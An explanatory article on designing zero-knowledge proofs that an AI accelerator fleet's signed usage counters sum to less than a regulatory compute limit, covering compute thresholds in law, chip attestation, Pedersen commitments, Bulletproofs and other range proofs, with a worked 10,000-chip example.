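# Zero-knowledge proofs that AI accelerator usage stayed within a compute limit

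## What the proof must show and what it is built from

A zero-knowledge proof of compute usage is a cryptographic proof that could let the operator of a fleet of AI accelerators show a regulator that the fleet did no more than a permitted amount of computation, without revealing how much it did. Accelerators are the specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), on which companies train and run AI models. The usual measure of their work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of the kind that makes up nearly all of a neural network's arithmetic. In the scheme, each chip keeps a running count of its operations and signs that count at the start and end of a reporting period. The operator keeps the signed readings and gives the regulator only a proof that the operations counted between them, summed across all the chips, do not exceed the limit.

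Nobody appears to have built such a proof or published a complete design for one. The parts exist separately, and most practical experience with them comes from digital identity and cryptocurrency.

### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators use training compute as a rough proxy for how capable, and so how dangerous, a model may be. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Its provider must then assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents.

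From October 2023 until its revocation in January 2025, the United States' Executive Order 14110 required developers to report any system whose training took more than $10^{26}$ operations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites this rule as a natural use for signed compute measurements. No federal statute has replaced it. *United States* (Tam, 2026), a lawyer's survey of frontier-AI rules from November 2026, describes the federal measures so far as largely voluntary and the mandatory proposals in Congress as still bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these bills, the FRONTIER Act, was being rewritten at the start of December 2026.

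The binding American thresholds therefore come from state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers foundation models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law*). That count includes compute spent on later fine-tuning and modification (La Nación, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its final text covers the same models as California's law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Its heavier duties fall on developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, a test that replaced one based on compute (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Illinois has a similar law that also starts in 2027 and adds independent audits (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

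A federal export rule of November 2026 also limits compute, but it limits capacity, meaning what the chips could do in a second, rather than usage. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for a data centre that will give companies headquartered in China, and in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is the combined maximum of about 750 NVIDIA H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A regulator can check capacity by counting chips, without a usage counter.

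Crossing one of the training thresholds brings duties but is not itself forbidden, so under present law a proof of low usage would serve as evidence that those duties do not apply. Hard caps on computation so far appear only in proposals for treaties and international pauses, several of which Ansari reviews.

Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on self-reported compute figures for enforcement, and that none of them has an independent technical means of checking those figures or detecting a training run that a developer left out. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes a California law that trusts developers to disclose the evidence behind their risk practices but also empowers public bodies to verify their claims. Verifying claims about compute requires a record to check them against, and the obvious candidate is the chips' usage log.

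Operators have reasons to keep such logs private. O'Gara and colleagues list the leakage of trade secrets among the main objections to hardware reporting, along with the power that detailed knowledge of chip activity would give a regulator inclined to overreach. Readings from every chip would show how much of a fleet was idle and how large a run was under way. The objection is stronger between rival states, where the operator may want to hide its capacity from the regulator most of all.

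### What accelerators count and sign today

Modern accelerators already record much of their own activity. Citing a RAND Corporation analysis, Ansari reports that the H100 has on-device performance counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power draw and traffic over its links to other chips. Engineers added these counters for debugging. Software can access them through firmware interfaces, so Ansari judges them the weakest basis for metering an operator who wants to cheat.

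Monitoring software collects such figures across a whole fleet. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, now generally available, runs a small program (an "agent") on the host computer of each group of GPUs. The agent streams utilisation, temperature, power and error data to a cloud service. NVIDIA earlier described the service as opt-in, read-only and installed by the customer. This design suits an owner who wants to find faulty or idle chips and has no reason to falsify the data. A regulator has less reason to trust the figures, because the operator controls the host computer and could alter them before they are sent.

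Fleet Intelligence also handles data that the chip does sign. On NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the agent requests an attestation report, which is a set of measurements that the GPU signs with credentials that trace back to NVIDIA's root key. Daily or on demand, a remote service compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA produces when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The report is evidence that the chip is genuine and runs the firmware and configuration it should.

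In the service as NVIDIA describes it, usage figures and signed statements are sent separately. Neither announcement mentions a chip that signs its own cumulative usage. Such a chip could still be on sale, but Ansari's survey makes this unlikely. It lists on-chip compute metering among the mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes, and cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, plus another 4 years before enough of the new chips are in use. The field-by-field specification of a product's attestation report would show whether the chip signs its cumulative usage, and other manufacturers have their own report formats.

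The manufacturer would have to add a function that O'Gara and colleagues call "compute accounting". The chip has a meter for clock cycles or some other indicator of activity, ideally inside a protected part of the hardware. The chip generates a pair of keys, shares the public key before any measurement, and signs each measurement with the private key. O'Gara and colleagues also point out that mechanisms of this general type may need only new firmware or drivers on existing hardware. This would shorten the wait, but the meter would then depend on components designed with other threats in mind.

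### Signatures, hashes and commitments

A digital signature scheme gives each signer a private key $sk$ and a linked public key $pk$. The signer uses $sk$ to compute a signature $\sigma$ on a message $m$. Anyone can run $\mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma)$, which returns 1 if the signature is valid and 0 otherwise. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message without $sk$, and changing one digit of a signed counter reading makes the old signature invalid. The manufacturer signs a certificate to show that $pk$ belongs to a real chip, usually through a short chain of intermediate keys starting from the manufacturer's root key.

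Signatures alone would be enough if privacy did not matter. The operator would send the regulator every signed reading, and the regulator would check the signatures and add up the readings. But ordinary signature verification takes the message as an input, so the regulator cannot check a signature on a reading it has not seen.

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short digest, often 256 bits. The digest is easy to compute, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover an unpredictable input from its digest or to find two inputs with the same digest. Signature schemes normally sign a message's digest instead of the message itself. A digest can also fix the contents of a record, so an operator who publishes the digest of a usage log today cannot swap in a different log next month.

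Publishing only the digest of a chip's usage would not hide the usage, because there are too few possible values. A chip in the worked example below can have at most about 2.6 billion different usage values in a month, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them within minutes and look for the match. The operator therefore hashes the usage together with a large random number, the blinding factor $r$, and publishes the commitment $C = H(v, r)$, where $v$ is the usage and $H$ is the hash function. The commitment is hiding, because a guesser would now have to try every $r$ as well. It is also binding, because the operator would need two inputs with the same digest to open $C$ as a different value. Other commitments use algebra instead of hashing, and some of them let anyone add up committed numbers without opening them.

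### Finite fields, circuits and zero-knowledge proofs

Proof systems work with numbers in a finite field. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$, for some prime $p$, with addition and multiplication that wrap round at $p$. With $p = 17$, $9 + 12 = 4$ and $3 - 5 = 15$. Every number except zero has an inverse, so division works too, and the familiar facts about polynomials still hold. But "less than" has no algebraic meaning in a finite field. When $p = 17$, for example, $-2$ and $15$ are the same element. Proving a statement such as "the total is at most the limit" therefore takes an extra step, called a range proof.

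A proof circuit is a list of equations over the field, called constraints, in which some variables are public and others secret. For example, the equation $b(b-1) = 0$ holds only if $b$ is 0 or 1, so it forces a secret variable to be a single bit. Larger statements break down into many such equations, and the work of making a proof grows with their number. Adding ten thousand numbers takes almost no work, because addition is native to the field. But common hash functions shuffle and combine individual bits, which the circuit has to represent one at a time, so a single hash can take many thousands of constraints. Most of the disagreement over how to build a usage proof comes from this difference in work.

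A zero-knowledge proof shows that the operator knows secret values that satisfy every equation in the circuit. An honest operator with valid values can always convince the regulator. Soundness means that an operator whose statement is false has only a negligible chance of convincing the regulator. The zero-knowledge property means that a program without access to the secret values could produce a transcript the regulator cannot tell from a real one, so the regulator learns nothing about those values from the real transcript.

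In many proof systems, the regulator can check equations in hidden numbers because the operator encodes the secret values as polynomials, so that all the constraints hold exactly when one polynomial identity holds. The operator commits to the polynomials before a random point $x$ is chosen, then reveals their values at $x$ with evidence that these match the commitments. The regulator checks the identity at that point. Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ can agree at no more than $d$ points, so a false identity passes with probability at most $d/p$. For a degree of about a billion ($2^{30}$) and a prime $p$ near $2^{254}$, this bound is about one in $2^{224}$. The operator mixes random terms into the polynomials so that the revealed values disclose nothing about the secret ones. In practice, the operator derives $x$ by hashing the commitments, so the proof is a single file that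 the regulator can check at any time.

### The statement in symbols

Let the registry contain $n$ chips with public keys $pk_1, \dots, pk_n$. The reporting period runs from $t_0$ to $t_1$, the limit is $L$, and $M$ is the most that one chip can do in the period. All of these are public. For each chip $i$ the operator holds a start reading $S_i$ with signature $\sigma_i$ and an end reading $E_i$ with signature $\tau_i$, and these stay secret. The operator proves knowledge of values such that, for every $i$ from 1 to $n$,

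$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk_i, (t_0, S_i), \sigma_i) = 1, \qquad \mathrm{Verify}(pk_i, (t_1, E_i), \tau_i) = 1, \qquad 0 \le E_i - S_i \le M,$$

and, for the fleet as a whole,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (E_i - S_i) \le L.$$

The proof must be a proof of knowledge, meaning it shows that the operator has valid signatures for the readings. Proving only that such signatures exist would be worthless, because for every possible reading some string of bits would pass the check. If the signature scheme is secure and the keys are safe, the operator can only have got the signatures from the chips.

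The time labels inside the signed messages stop an operator from passing off an old end reading as the new one. The bounds on each difference are needed because arithmetic in the field wraps around at $p$. The lower bound stops a negative difference from cancelling usage elsewhere in the fleet, which could happen if a counter reset during the month and left $E_i$ smaller than $S_i$. The upper bound stops the sum from wrapping around, provided that $nM < p$.

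The regulator still learns that the total is at most $L$ and, in this form, the number of chips. If the regulator could demand new proofs for limits it chose, it could narrow down the total by binary search, so the law or treaty has to fix $L$ beforehand.

### The worked example

An example fleet has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The reporting period is 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, and the limit is $10^{25}$ FLOP. Counting in units of $10^{12}$ FLOP keeps the numbers short.

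| Quantity | FLOP | Units of $10^{12}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Limit $L$ | $10^{25}$ | $10^{13}$ |
| True total of the fleet | $8 \times 10^{24}$ | $8 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Most that one chip can do, $M$ | $2.592 \times 10^{21}$ | $2.592 \times 10^{9}$ |
| Most that the fleet can do | $2.592 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.592 \times 10^{13}$ |

Rounding each reading down to whole units changes a chip's measured usage by less than one unit, so the fleet's total error is below 10,000 units, or one billionth of the limit.

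A proof is useful here because the fleet could have exceeded the limit but did not. If the operator had 3,858 chips or fewer, running them all at full speed for the whole month would still use less than $10^{25}$ FLOP, so counting the chips would be enough to show compliance.

One chip's usage fits in 32 bits and the largest possible fleet total fits in 45, both far below the primes of around 254 bits that many proof systems use. Some newer systems use primes of about 31 bits for speed. In those systems, even a single chip's maximum usage would wrap around, so the circuit has to split each number into pieces.

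The example assumes a counter that records operations, because one that records active clock cycles could leave a compliant operator unable to prove compliance. The regulator could convert cycles into FLOP at the peak rate, which would give a safe upper bound. But a true total of $8 \times 10^{12}$ units means that the chips averaged about 31 per cent of their peak. If they were busy all month at that efficiency, the bound would be $2.592 \times 10^{13}$ units, more than two and a half times the limit.

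The EU's threshold applies to a model, while the proof covers a fleet. If the whole fleet did at most $10^{25}$ FLOP in the period, then no training run that took place wholly inside that fleet and period exceeded $10^{25}$. But a two-month run at the example's rate would reach $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP while both monthly proofs passed, and a run spread over two operators' fleets could also exceed the threshold while both operators' proofs passed. California's rule also counts later fine-tuning, so the proof is even weaker evidence that a model is below that rule's threshold. A fleet may also exceed the limit through a hundred small runs, or by answering users' queries, although no model comes near the threshold. A fleet limit is therefore stricter and cruder than the Act's rule, and a legislator who wanted to rely on this proof would have to choose a fleet limit deliberately or find a way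 to add up usage by model.

### What the proof takes for granted

Cryptography can show that signed numbers add up to no more than $L$, but not that the numbers were true when the chips signed them. The proof depends on three assumptions about the world outside it.

The counter must be accurate, because one that runs at half speed still yields valid signatures and a valid proof. It must record all the relevant work, keep its count across restarts, and resist tampering by an operator with physical access to the chip. O'Gara and colleagues name tampering with the meter as one of the first attacks to expect.

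The attestation key must never have left the chip, because anyone who extracts it can sign any reading. In the example, a cheat with one stolen key can hide at most $M$, about 0.026 per cent of the limit, so cheating on a useful scale would take a great many keys or one from higher up the manufacturer's chain.

The registry must be complete. Suppose that the fleet did $1.2 \times 10^{13}$ units of work, spread evenly over its 10,000 chips. The operator could bring the provable total under the limit by leaving just 1,667 chips off the registry. O'Gara and colleagues raise the same concern about selective reporting. Ansari rates a registry that follows each chip from factory to disposal as achievable in the near term, partly because so few plants can make advanced chips.

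### Four positions

Given these assumptions, the open design question is how to convince the regulator that the readings are genuine while keeping them hidden. In-circuit verification would check all 20,000 signatures inside the proof circuit, in the formats that chips use today. This would require the least work from the manufacturer and the most from the operator's provers. With on-chip commitments, each chip would commit to its counter and sign the commitment. The regulator could then check the signature outside the proof circuit, and only the sum would need a proof. Proof-friendly signatures would keep the checking inside the circuit, but the chip would use a signature scheme that takes few constraints to verify. Sceptics would avoid proofs over counter readings altogether and rely on trusted devices that compute the sum, on inspectors, or on proofs about the training work itself.

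## Proving that a hidden total is within a limit

All the cryptographic designs add up usage figures that the regulator cannot see, then prove that the sum is no more than $L$. A design that verifies signatures inside a proof circuit does the addition there. Other designs use a commitment with enough algebraic structure for the regulator to add the figures without seeing them. The last step is always a range proof, which applies only to the number inside the commitment or circuit. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes software that lets one AI agent prove a fact about private data to another. Gopalakrishna regards the main limitation of such schemes as the proof's inability to show that the committed number matches the original record. The designs differ in how they establish that match.

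### Commitments that add up

The Pedersen commitment works in a group, usually the points of an elliptic curve. Adding two points gives a third, and adding a point $G$ to itself $v$ times gives $vG$. Computing $vG$ is quick even when $v$ has seventy digits, but nobody knows a feasible way for an ordinary computer to recover a random $v$ from $vG$. This is the discrete logarithm problem. The number of points is a large prime $p$, so the multipliers behave like elements of the finite field with $p$ elements. To commit to a value $v$, the committer picks a random blinding factor $r$ and computes

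$$C = vG + rH.$$

Here $H$ is a second public point, not a hash function, and the scheme is safe only if nobody knows which multiple of $G$ equals $H$.

For every possible value there is exactly one blinding factor that gives the same $C$, so the commitment hides $v$ even from someone with unlimited computing power. Binding is weaker because it holds only if the operator's computing power is limited. If the operator could open $C$ both as $(v, r)$ and as $(v', r')$, then $(v - v')G = (r' - r)H$, and dividing by $r' - r$ would give $H$ as a known multiple of $G$. The operator therefore cannot change the value without solving a discrete logarithm, which a large quantum computer could do.

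Two commitments add to a commitment to the sum:

$$(v_1G + r_1H) + (v_2G + r_2H) = (v_1 + v_2)G + (r_1 + r_2)H.$$

Suppose the regulator holds commitments to chip $i$'s start reading $S_i$ and end reading $E_i$, with blinding factors $r_i$ and $r_i'$. Subtracting the first commitment from the second gives a commitment $C_i$ to the chip's usage $u_i = E_i - S_i$, with blinding factor $r_i' - r_i$. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) uses the same subtraction on timestamps to prove that enough time passed between two checkpoints without revealing either time. The two blinding factors must differ, because equal factors would cancel and leave $u_iG$, from which the regulator could find $u_i$ by trial and error.

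The regulator then adds the commitments for the whole fleet and subtracts the result from $L \cdot G$:

$$K = L \cdot G - \sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i = sG - \rho H, \qquad s = L - \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i,$$

where $\rho$ is the sum of the blinding factors. $K$ is a commitment to the slack $s$, the amount of computation that the operator was still allowed to do. In the worked example $s = 10^{13} - 8 \times 10^{12} = 2 \times 10^{12}$ units. The regulator has computed $K$ itself, so the operator has no chance to substitute another number. Gopalakrishna's software derives a commitment in the same way to show that a client's order of 7.35 million dollars is within a cap of 10 million.

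The regulator can also add commitments from different months, which helps with the training run that spans two reporting periods. It could ask for a proof that the two-month total is at most $L$, which the operator could not give at the example's rate. Adding two operators' commitments is just as easy, but proving anything about their combined slack is harder because neither operator knows it.

### Why the slack needs a range proof

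The fleet is within the limit exactly when $s \ge 0$, but elements of a finite field are neither positive nor negative. If the fleet had done $1.2 \times 10^{13}$ units of work, the slack would be $-2 \times 10^{12}$, which is the same field element as $p - 2 \times 10^{12}$, a positive number more than seventy digits long. A verifier could not tell a commitment to this value from a commitment to a valid slack.

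The operator therefore proves that $s$ lies between 0 and $2^{64} - 1$. An honest slack is at most $L$, which is below $2^{44}$, so it fits easily in this interval, while a "negative" slack is close to $p$ and far outside it. Forty-four bits would be enough, but the usual constructions use bit lengths that are powers of two.

The total also needs a bound. Suppose $p = 17$, the limit is 5 and the allowed slack is 0 to 7. A total of 7 gives $5 - 7 = -2$, which is 15 in this field, so it correctly fails. But a total of 15 gives $5 - 15 = -10$, which is 7 in this field, so it wrongly passes. The per-chip bounds prevent this. If each $u_i$ fits in 32 bits, the example fleet's total is below $4.3 \times 10^{13}$, which is too small for the slack to wrap around to a small positive number.

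A 32-bit check allows differences up to about $4.3 \times 10^9$ units. This limit is somewhat more than a chip can do, but still small enough to prevent wrap-around.

Cryptocurrencies face the same problem in confidential transactions, where payment amounts are hidden. *SoK* (Christ, Baldimtsi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of range proofs, explains that a sender who could commit to a negative output could create coins out of nothing. Most of the engineering experience with range proofs comes from this application.

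### A proof for each bit

The oldest of the three main constructions is also the easiest to follow. The operator writes $s$ in binary, as bits $b_0$ to $b_{63}$, and makes a separate commitment $B_j = b_jG + r_jH$ to each. It chooses the blinding factors so that

$$B_0 + 2B_1 + 4B_2 + \dots + 2^{63}B_{63} = K,$$

an equation that the regulator can check directly. In the example $s$ takes 41 bits, and the other 23 commitments are to zero. The operator still has to show that every $B_j$ contains a 0 or a 1, since a "bit" of $-1$ or of a billion would defeat the purpose.

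If $b_j = 0$, then $B_j$ is a multiple of $H$ and the operator knows the multiplier. If $b_j = 1$, the same is true of $B_j - G$. So the operator needs to prove that it knows the multiplier for one of these two points, without revealing which.

The operator can prove this for a single point $Y = rH$ with Claus Schnorr's three-message protocol. The operator picks a random $w$ and sends $A = wH$. The regulator replies with a random challenge $e$. The operator answers with $z = w + er$, and the regulator checks that $zH = A + eY$. Someone who knew $e$ beforehand could cheat by choosing $z$ first and setting $A = zH - eY$.

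The proof for a bit relies on this weakness. The operator fakes the exchange for the false alternative, using a challenge it picked beforehand, and answers honestly for the true one. The regulator sends one challenge $e$ and requires the two alternatives' challenges to add up to it. The operator can therefore choose only one of them in advance, and the regulator cannot tell which. If the operator derives $e$ by hashing instead of receiving it from the regulator, it includes the limit, the reporting period and the registry in the hash input so that nobody can reuse the proof for another month.

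Gopalakrishna implemented this construction in about 300 lines of Python. A 64-bit proof took up 56.5 kilobytes, and making and checking it took about a second and a half each. He also tried 2,000 randomised forgeries with a "bit" equal to 2. All failed, though he calls this a sanity check and not evidence of soundness. His proof is larger than the method requires. Bünz, Bootle and colleagues (2017), in *Bulletproofs*, count one point and about three field elements per bit, or roughly 8 kilobytes for 64 bits. Much of the difference probably comes from how his code writes out the numbers.

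Even at the lower figure, the proof size grows in proportion to the number of bits. For 10,000 chips with 32 bits each, the bit proofs would take about 41 megabytes.

### Bulletproofs

Bünz and colleagues replaced the separate bit proofs with a single statement about an inner product, which is the number you get by multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Let $\mathbf a$ be the list of the $k$ bits of $s$, and let $\mathbf a'$ be the same list with 1 subtracted from every entry. The operator commits to both lists in a single point, using a separate public generator for each entry. The slack is in range if

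$$\langle \mathbf a, \mathbf 2 \rangle = s, \qquad \mathbf a \circ \mathbf a' = \mathbf 0, \qquad \mathbf a' = \mathbf a - \mathbf 1.$$

Here $\mathbf 2$ is the list $(1, 2, 4, \dots, 2^{k-1})$, angle brackets denote the inner product, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The last two conditions force every entry of $\mathbf a$ to be 0 or 1. For $k = 64$, all the conditions together amount to 129 equations.

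Random numbers reduce these to one. If a list $\mathbf c$ contains anything other than zeros, the polynomial $c_1 + c_2y + \dots + c_ky^{k-1}$ is almost certain to be nonzero at a random $y$. With $\mathbf y = (1, y, \dots, y^{k-1})$ and a second random number $z$, all the conditions combine into

$$\big\langle \mathbf a - z\mathbf 1,\ \ \mathbf y \circ (\mathbf a' + z\mathbf 1) + z^2\,\mathbf 2 \big\rangle = z^2 s + \delta(y, z),$$

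where the regulator can compute $\delta(y,z)$ by itself.

Revealing the two lists on the left would expose the bits, so the operator adds to each list a random list multiplied by an unknown $x$. The inner product is now a quadratic polynomial in $x$ whose constant term is the quantity above. The operator commits to the other two coefficients, receives a random value for $x$, and computes the blinded lists at that value only. The regulator uses $K$ once, to check that the constant term contains the right slack.

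The blinded lists disclose nothing, but they contain 128 numbers. A recursive step shortens them. Take two lists $\mathbf f$ and $\mathbf g$ of even length and split each into halves, $\mathbf f_1, \mathbf f_2$ and $\mathbf g_1, \mathbf g_2$. The operator sends two points that commit to the halves crosswise, including the products $\langle \mathbf f_1, \mathbf g_2\rangle$ and $\langle \mathbf f_2, \mathbf g_1\rangle$. After a new random challenge $x$, it folds the lists into

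$$\mathbf f' = x\mathbf f_1 + x^{-1}\mathbf f_2, \qquad \mathbf g' = x^{-1}\mathbf g_1 + x\,\mathbf g_2.$$

Multiplying out gives

$$\langle \mathbf f', \mathbf g'\rangle = \langle \mathbf f, \mathbf g\rangle + x^2\langle \mathbf f_1, \mathbf g_2\rangle + x^{-2}\langle \mathbf f_2, \mathbf g_1\rangle,$$

so a claim about the long lists has become a claim about lists half as long. With $\mathbf f = (3, 5)$, $\mathbf g = (2, 4)$ and $x = 2$, for instance, the folded lists are the single numbers 8.5 and 9. Their product is 76.5, which equals $26 + 4 \times 12 + 10/4$. An operator who lied about the original product of 26 would have to have guessed the challenge.

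Six rounds reduce the lists of 64 entries to single numbers, and each round adds two points to the proof. The full proof has $2\log_2 k + 4$ points and 5 field elements. For the example's slack, $k = 64$, so the proof has 16 points and 5 field elements, all 32 bytes each, for a total of 672 bytes. Gopalakrishna measured this same size with an existing library, and the proof took 11.5 milliseconds to make and 1.8 milliseconds to check.

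### Ten thousand chips at once

One Bulletproof can also cover many values by joining their bits into a single list. For $m$ values of $k$ bits each, the proof contains $2\log_2(km) + 4$ points and 5 field elements. The list's length must be a power of two, so implementations round up the number of values. Monero (2020), a cryptocurrency that hides payment amounts, does this for every transaction.

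Padding with commitments to zero brings the example's 10,000 differences to 16,384. At 32 bits each, the list has $2^{14} \times 2^5 = 2^{19}$ entries. The proof has 42 points and 5 numbers, or 1,504 bytes, which is little more than twice the size of the proof for the slack alone. The operator could also fit the slack into the padding by splitting it into two 32-bit numbers.

The work of checking the proof still grows with the number of bits, because the regulator has to recombine the public generators, and there are two for every bit. In the largest test by Bünz and colleagues, a proof for 512 values of 64 bits was 1,253 bytes long and took 12.2 seconds to make and 0.76 seconds to check, on one thread of a laptop processor held at 2 gigahertz. The example has sixteen times as many bits, so if the times keep growing in proportion, the operator would need a little over three minutes to make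 the proof and the regulator about 12 seconds to check it.

Checking many separate Bulletproofs together is faster than using a single proof, because the regulator can combine them with random weights and handle the shared generators only once. The figures below apply Bünz and colleagues' measurements to the example fleet.

| Arrangement | Size of proofs | Time to make | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
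| One proof for 16,384 values of 32 bits | 1.5 KB | 195 s | 12 s |
| 157 proofs for 64 values each, of 64 bits | 166 KB | 250 s | 0.9 s |
| 10,000 proofs for one value each, of 32 bits | 6.1 MB | 150 s | 3.8 s |

The middle row looks like the best choice. The regulator must receive a 32-byte commitment for every chip anyway, 320 kilobytes in all, so shrinking the proofs from 166 kilobytes to 1.5 saves little. Bünz and colleagues describe a similar case, a proof that a Bitcoin exchange with two million customers is solvent. They estimated that Bulletproofs would shrink the range proofs from more than 13 gigabytes to under 2 kilobytes, but the customers' commitments would still take 62 megabytes.

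These times are all short enough for an operator who reports once a month. But they are extrapolations, and live systems use much smaller proofs. Monero, for example, allows at most 16 values in a transaction.

### Shorter and faster range proofs

Several later constructions improve slightly on these figures. In *Bulletproofs+*, Chung, Han and colleagues (2020) cut the 64-bit proof to 576 bytes by modifying the inner-product step. The saving is 96 bytes however many values the proof covers, so the example's large proof would shrink from 1,504 bytes to 1,408. They reported computing times comparable to the original's. In the blockchain project Tari's own implementation, checking a proof took about as long as in a well-known Bulletproofs library, but making one took 30 per cent longer.

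Bulletproofs++, by Eagen, Kanjalkar and colleagues (2022), replaces bits with larger digits. A 64-bit number has only 16 digits in base 16, and the operator has to show that each one appears in a public table of the numbers 0 to 15. This kind of proof is called a lookup. If $d_1, \dots, d_{16}$ are the digits and $m_t$ is the number of times that $t$ occurs among them, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{16} \frac{1}{X + d_i} = \sum_{t=0}^{15} \frac{m_t}{X + t},$$

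and a digit outside the table would leave a term on the left with nothing to match it. The regulator checks the equation at a random $X$. A 64-bit proof takes roughly 4 milliseconds to make and 0.9 to check, which is about five and three times faster than Bulletproofs.

Another family of range proofs relies on Lagrange's theorem that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. Since a sum of squares cannot be negative, a prover can show that the slack is non-negative by proving that it equals the sum of four squares. This reasoning also fails in a finite field, where a sum of squares can equal a negative number. Christ and colleagues give the example of arithmetic modulo 5, where $0^2 + 1^2 + 2^2 + 2^2 = 9$ is the same element as $-1$. Older schemes avoided this problem by using commitments in groups whose size nobody knows, which required a trusted setup.

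Sharp, a newer scheme, works with ordinary Pedersen commitments. Its proofs are short and very quick to make, but its basic versions achieve only a relaxed form of soundness. Christ and colleagues consider this enough for anonymous credentials but not for every proof about hidden payments. A designer would have to show that it is enough for a usage total.

Hash chains are faster still. An issuer commits to a value $v$ by applying a hash function $v$ times to a random seed. To prove that $v$ is at least $t$, the holder reveals the result after $v - t$ applications, and the checker applies the hash $t$ more times. Refined versions take microseconds to check. The issuer must be trusted to form the commitment correctly, and the chip could play that role. But these commitments cannot be added together, so they could prove a bound for one chip but not for a fleet.

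### The check inside a general proof circuit

If the readings are already secret variables in a proof circuit, the operator needs no Pedersen commitments. It adds 64 further variables $b_0, \dots, b_{63}$ for the bits of the slack, with the constraints

$$b_j(b_j - 1) = 0 \ \text{ for each } j, \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{63} 2^j b_j = L - \sum_{i=1}^{n}(E_i - S_i).$$

Each of the 10,000 differences needs 32 constraints, one per bit, and one more to tie the bits to the reading. That makes 330,000 constraints in all. The circuit that Bünz and colleagues used for one SHA-256 hash has about 25,400 multiplications, so the fleet's range checks take about as much work as 13 hashes, which is little for such circuits. A lookup table of all 16-bit numbers would replace each chip's 32 per-bit constraints with two lookups.

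The resources needed are different when a proof only has to show that one committed number is within a range. Christ and colleagues compared specialised range proofs with Groth16, a general-purpose system whose proofs are the same small size for any circuit.

| 64-bit range proof | Size | Time to make | Time to check | Trusted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs | 675 bytes | 12.0 ms | 2.5 ms | No |
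| Sharp (relaxed soundness) | 389 bytes | 1.2 ms | 0.75 ms | No |
| Groth16 | 192 bytes | about 34 ms | 4 ms | Yes |

The times for Sharp come from a different machine. Groth16 is slower here partly because its circuit has to recompute the commitment as well as check the bits. For larger statements, the regulator can check a Groth16 proof faster than a Bulletproof, because only the Bulletproof's checking time grows with the circuit. Christ and colleagues suggest that a system that already uses a general-purpose proof elsewhere may as well use it for the range check. This is the natural choice for designs that verify signatures inside the circuit. Bulletproofs suit designs in which the regulator already holds a commitment for every chip.

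### What the regulator still learns

A valid proof shows that the total is within $L$, but not how close it is to $L$. A regulator who holds a commitment for each registered chip can count the chips. The operator could hide the number by adding commitments to zero, but only if the regulator could not match commitments to chips, and the regulator would then have trouble checking that no chip was missing. A general proof circuit can keep the number of chips secret, and its size reveals only the largest fleet it can handle.

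A missing proof can also reveal information. An operator who exceeded the limit cannot make a valid proof, so a regulator who receives nothing on the due date will suspect a breach, although a broken chip or a lost reading would also prevent a proof. The timing of requests can be revealing too. Gopalakrishna points out that a burst of checks on client orders reveals trading activity even though every amount stays hidden. For compute usage, a fixed monthly reporting date would remove most of this leak, as long as the operator had to report in idle months as well.

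## The case for verifying today's chip signatures inside the proof

In-circuit verification is the most conservative way to tie the hidden figures to the chips, because it leaves today's signatures unchanged and makes the proof system handle the difficult part. Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat, two cryptographers at Google, developed this approach for identity documents, so that a phone could prove its owner is over 18 without showing their digital driving licence. Older designs use signatures invented for such proofs. Frigo and shelat (2026) call one of these, BBS+, elegant in *ZK for legacy schemes*, but object that it requires changes to the secure element, the part of a phone that protects its keys. They argue in *ZK Credentials from ECDSA* (2025) that "People/standards coordination is expensive" and that a designer can't ignore the work already done on standard data formats.

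The rules for Europe's digital identity wallet require a secure element to take part whenever someone presents a credential, but the secure elements in consumer phones can in practice sign only with ECDSA, an older standard algorithm. *Schnorr-Type Proofs of Possession for ECDSA Device Binding* (Celi, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a key reason why the first version of the wallet did not use anonymous credentials. It uses batches of single-use credentials instead.

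The argument applies less strongly to accelerators. No chip seems to sign its cumulative usage yet, so the manufacturer has to change something anyway. Still, adding a number to a report the chip already signs is a much smaller change than replacing the signature algorithm, which would affect key generation, certificates and perhaps circuits fixed in silicon. On the other hand, only a few companies design advanced accelerators, and governments have more influence over them than over the whole phone industry. The argument is therefore strongest for chips already in data centres, which might accept new firmware but can't get new signing hardware.

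### What the chips sign, and how

The relevant standard, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), lets a host computer ask a component to identify itself and report on its firmware. NVIDIA (2025) documents SPDM version 1.1 for its networking devices, with the hash function SHA-384 and the elliptic curve P-384. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the NVLink 6 switch chip and several generations of network adapter among these devices. For parts inside its switch systems, NVIDIA lists the same hash function and curve and states that only the part itself can access its private key.

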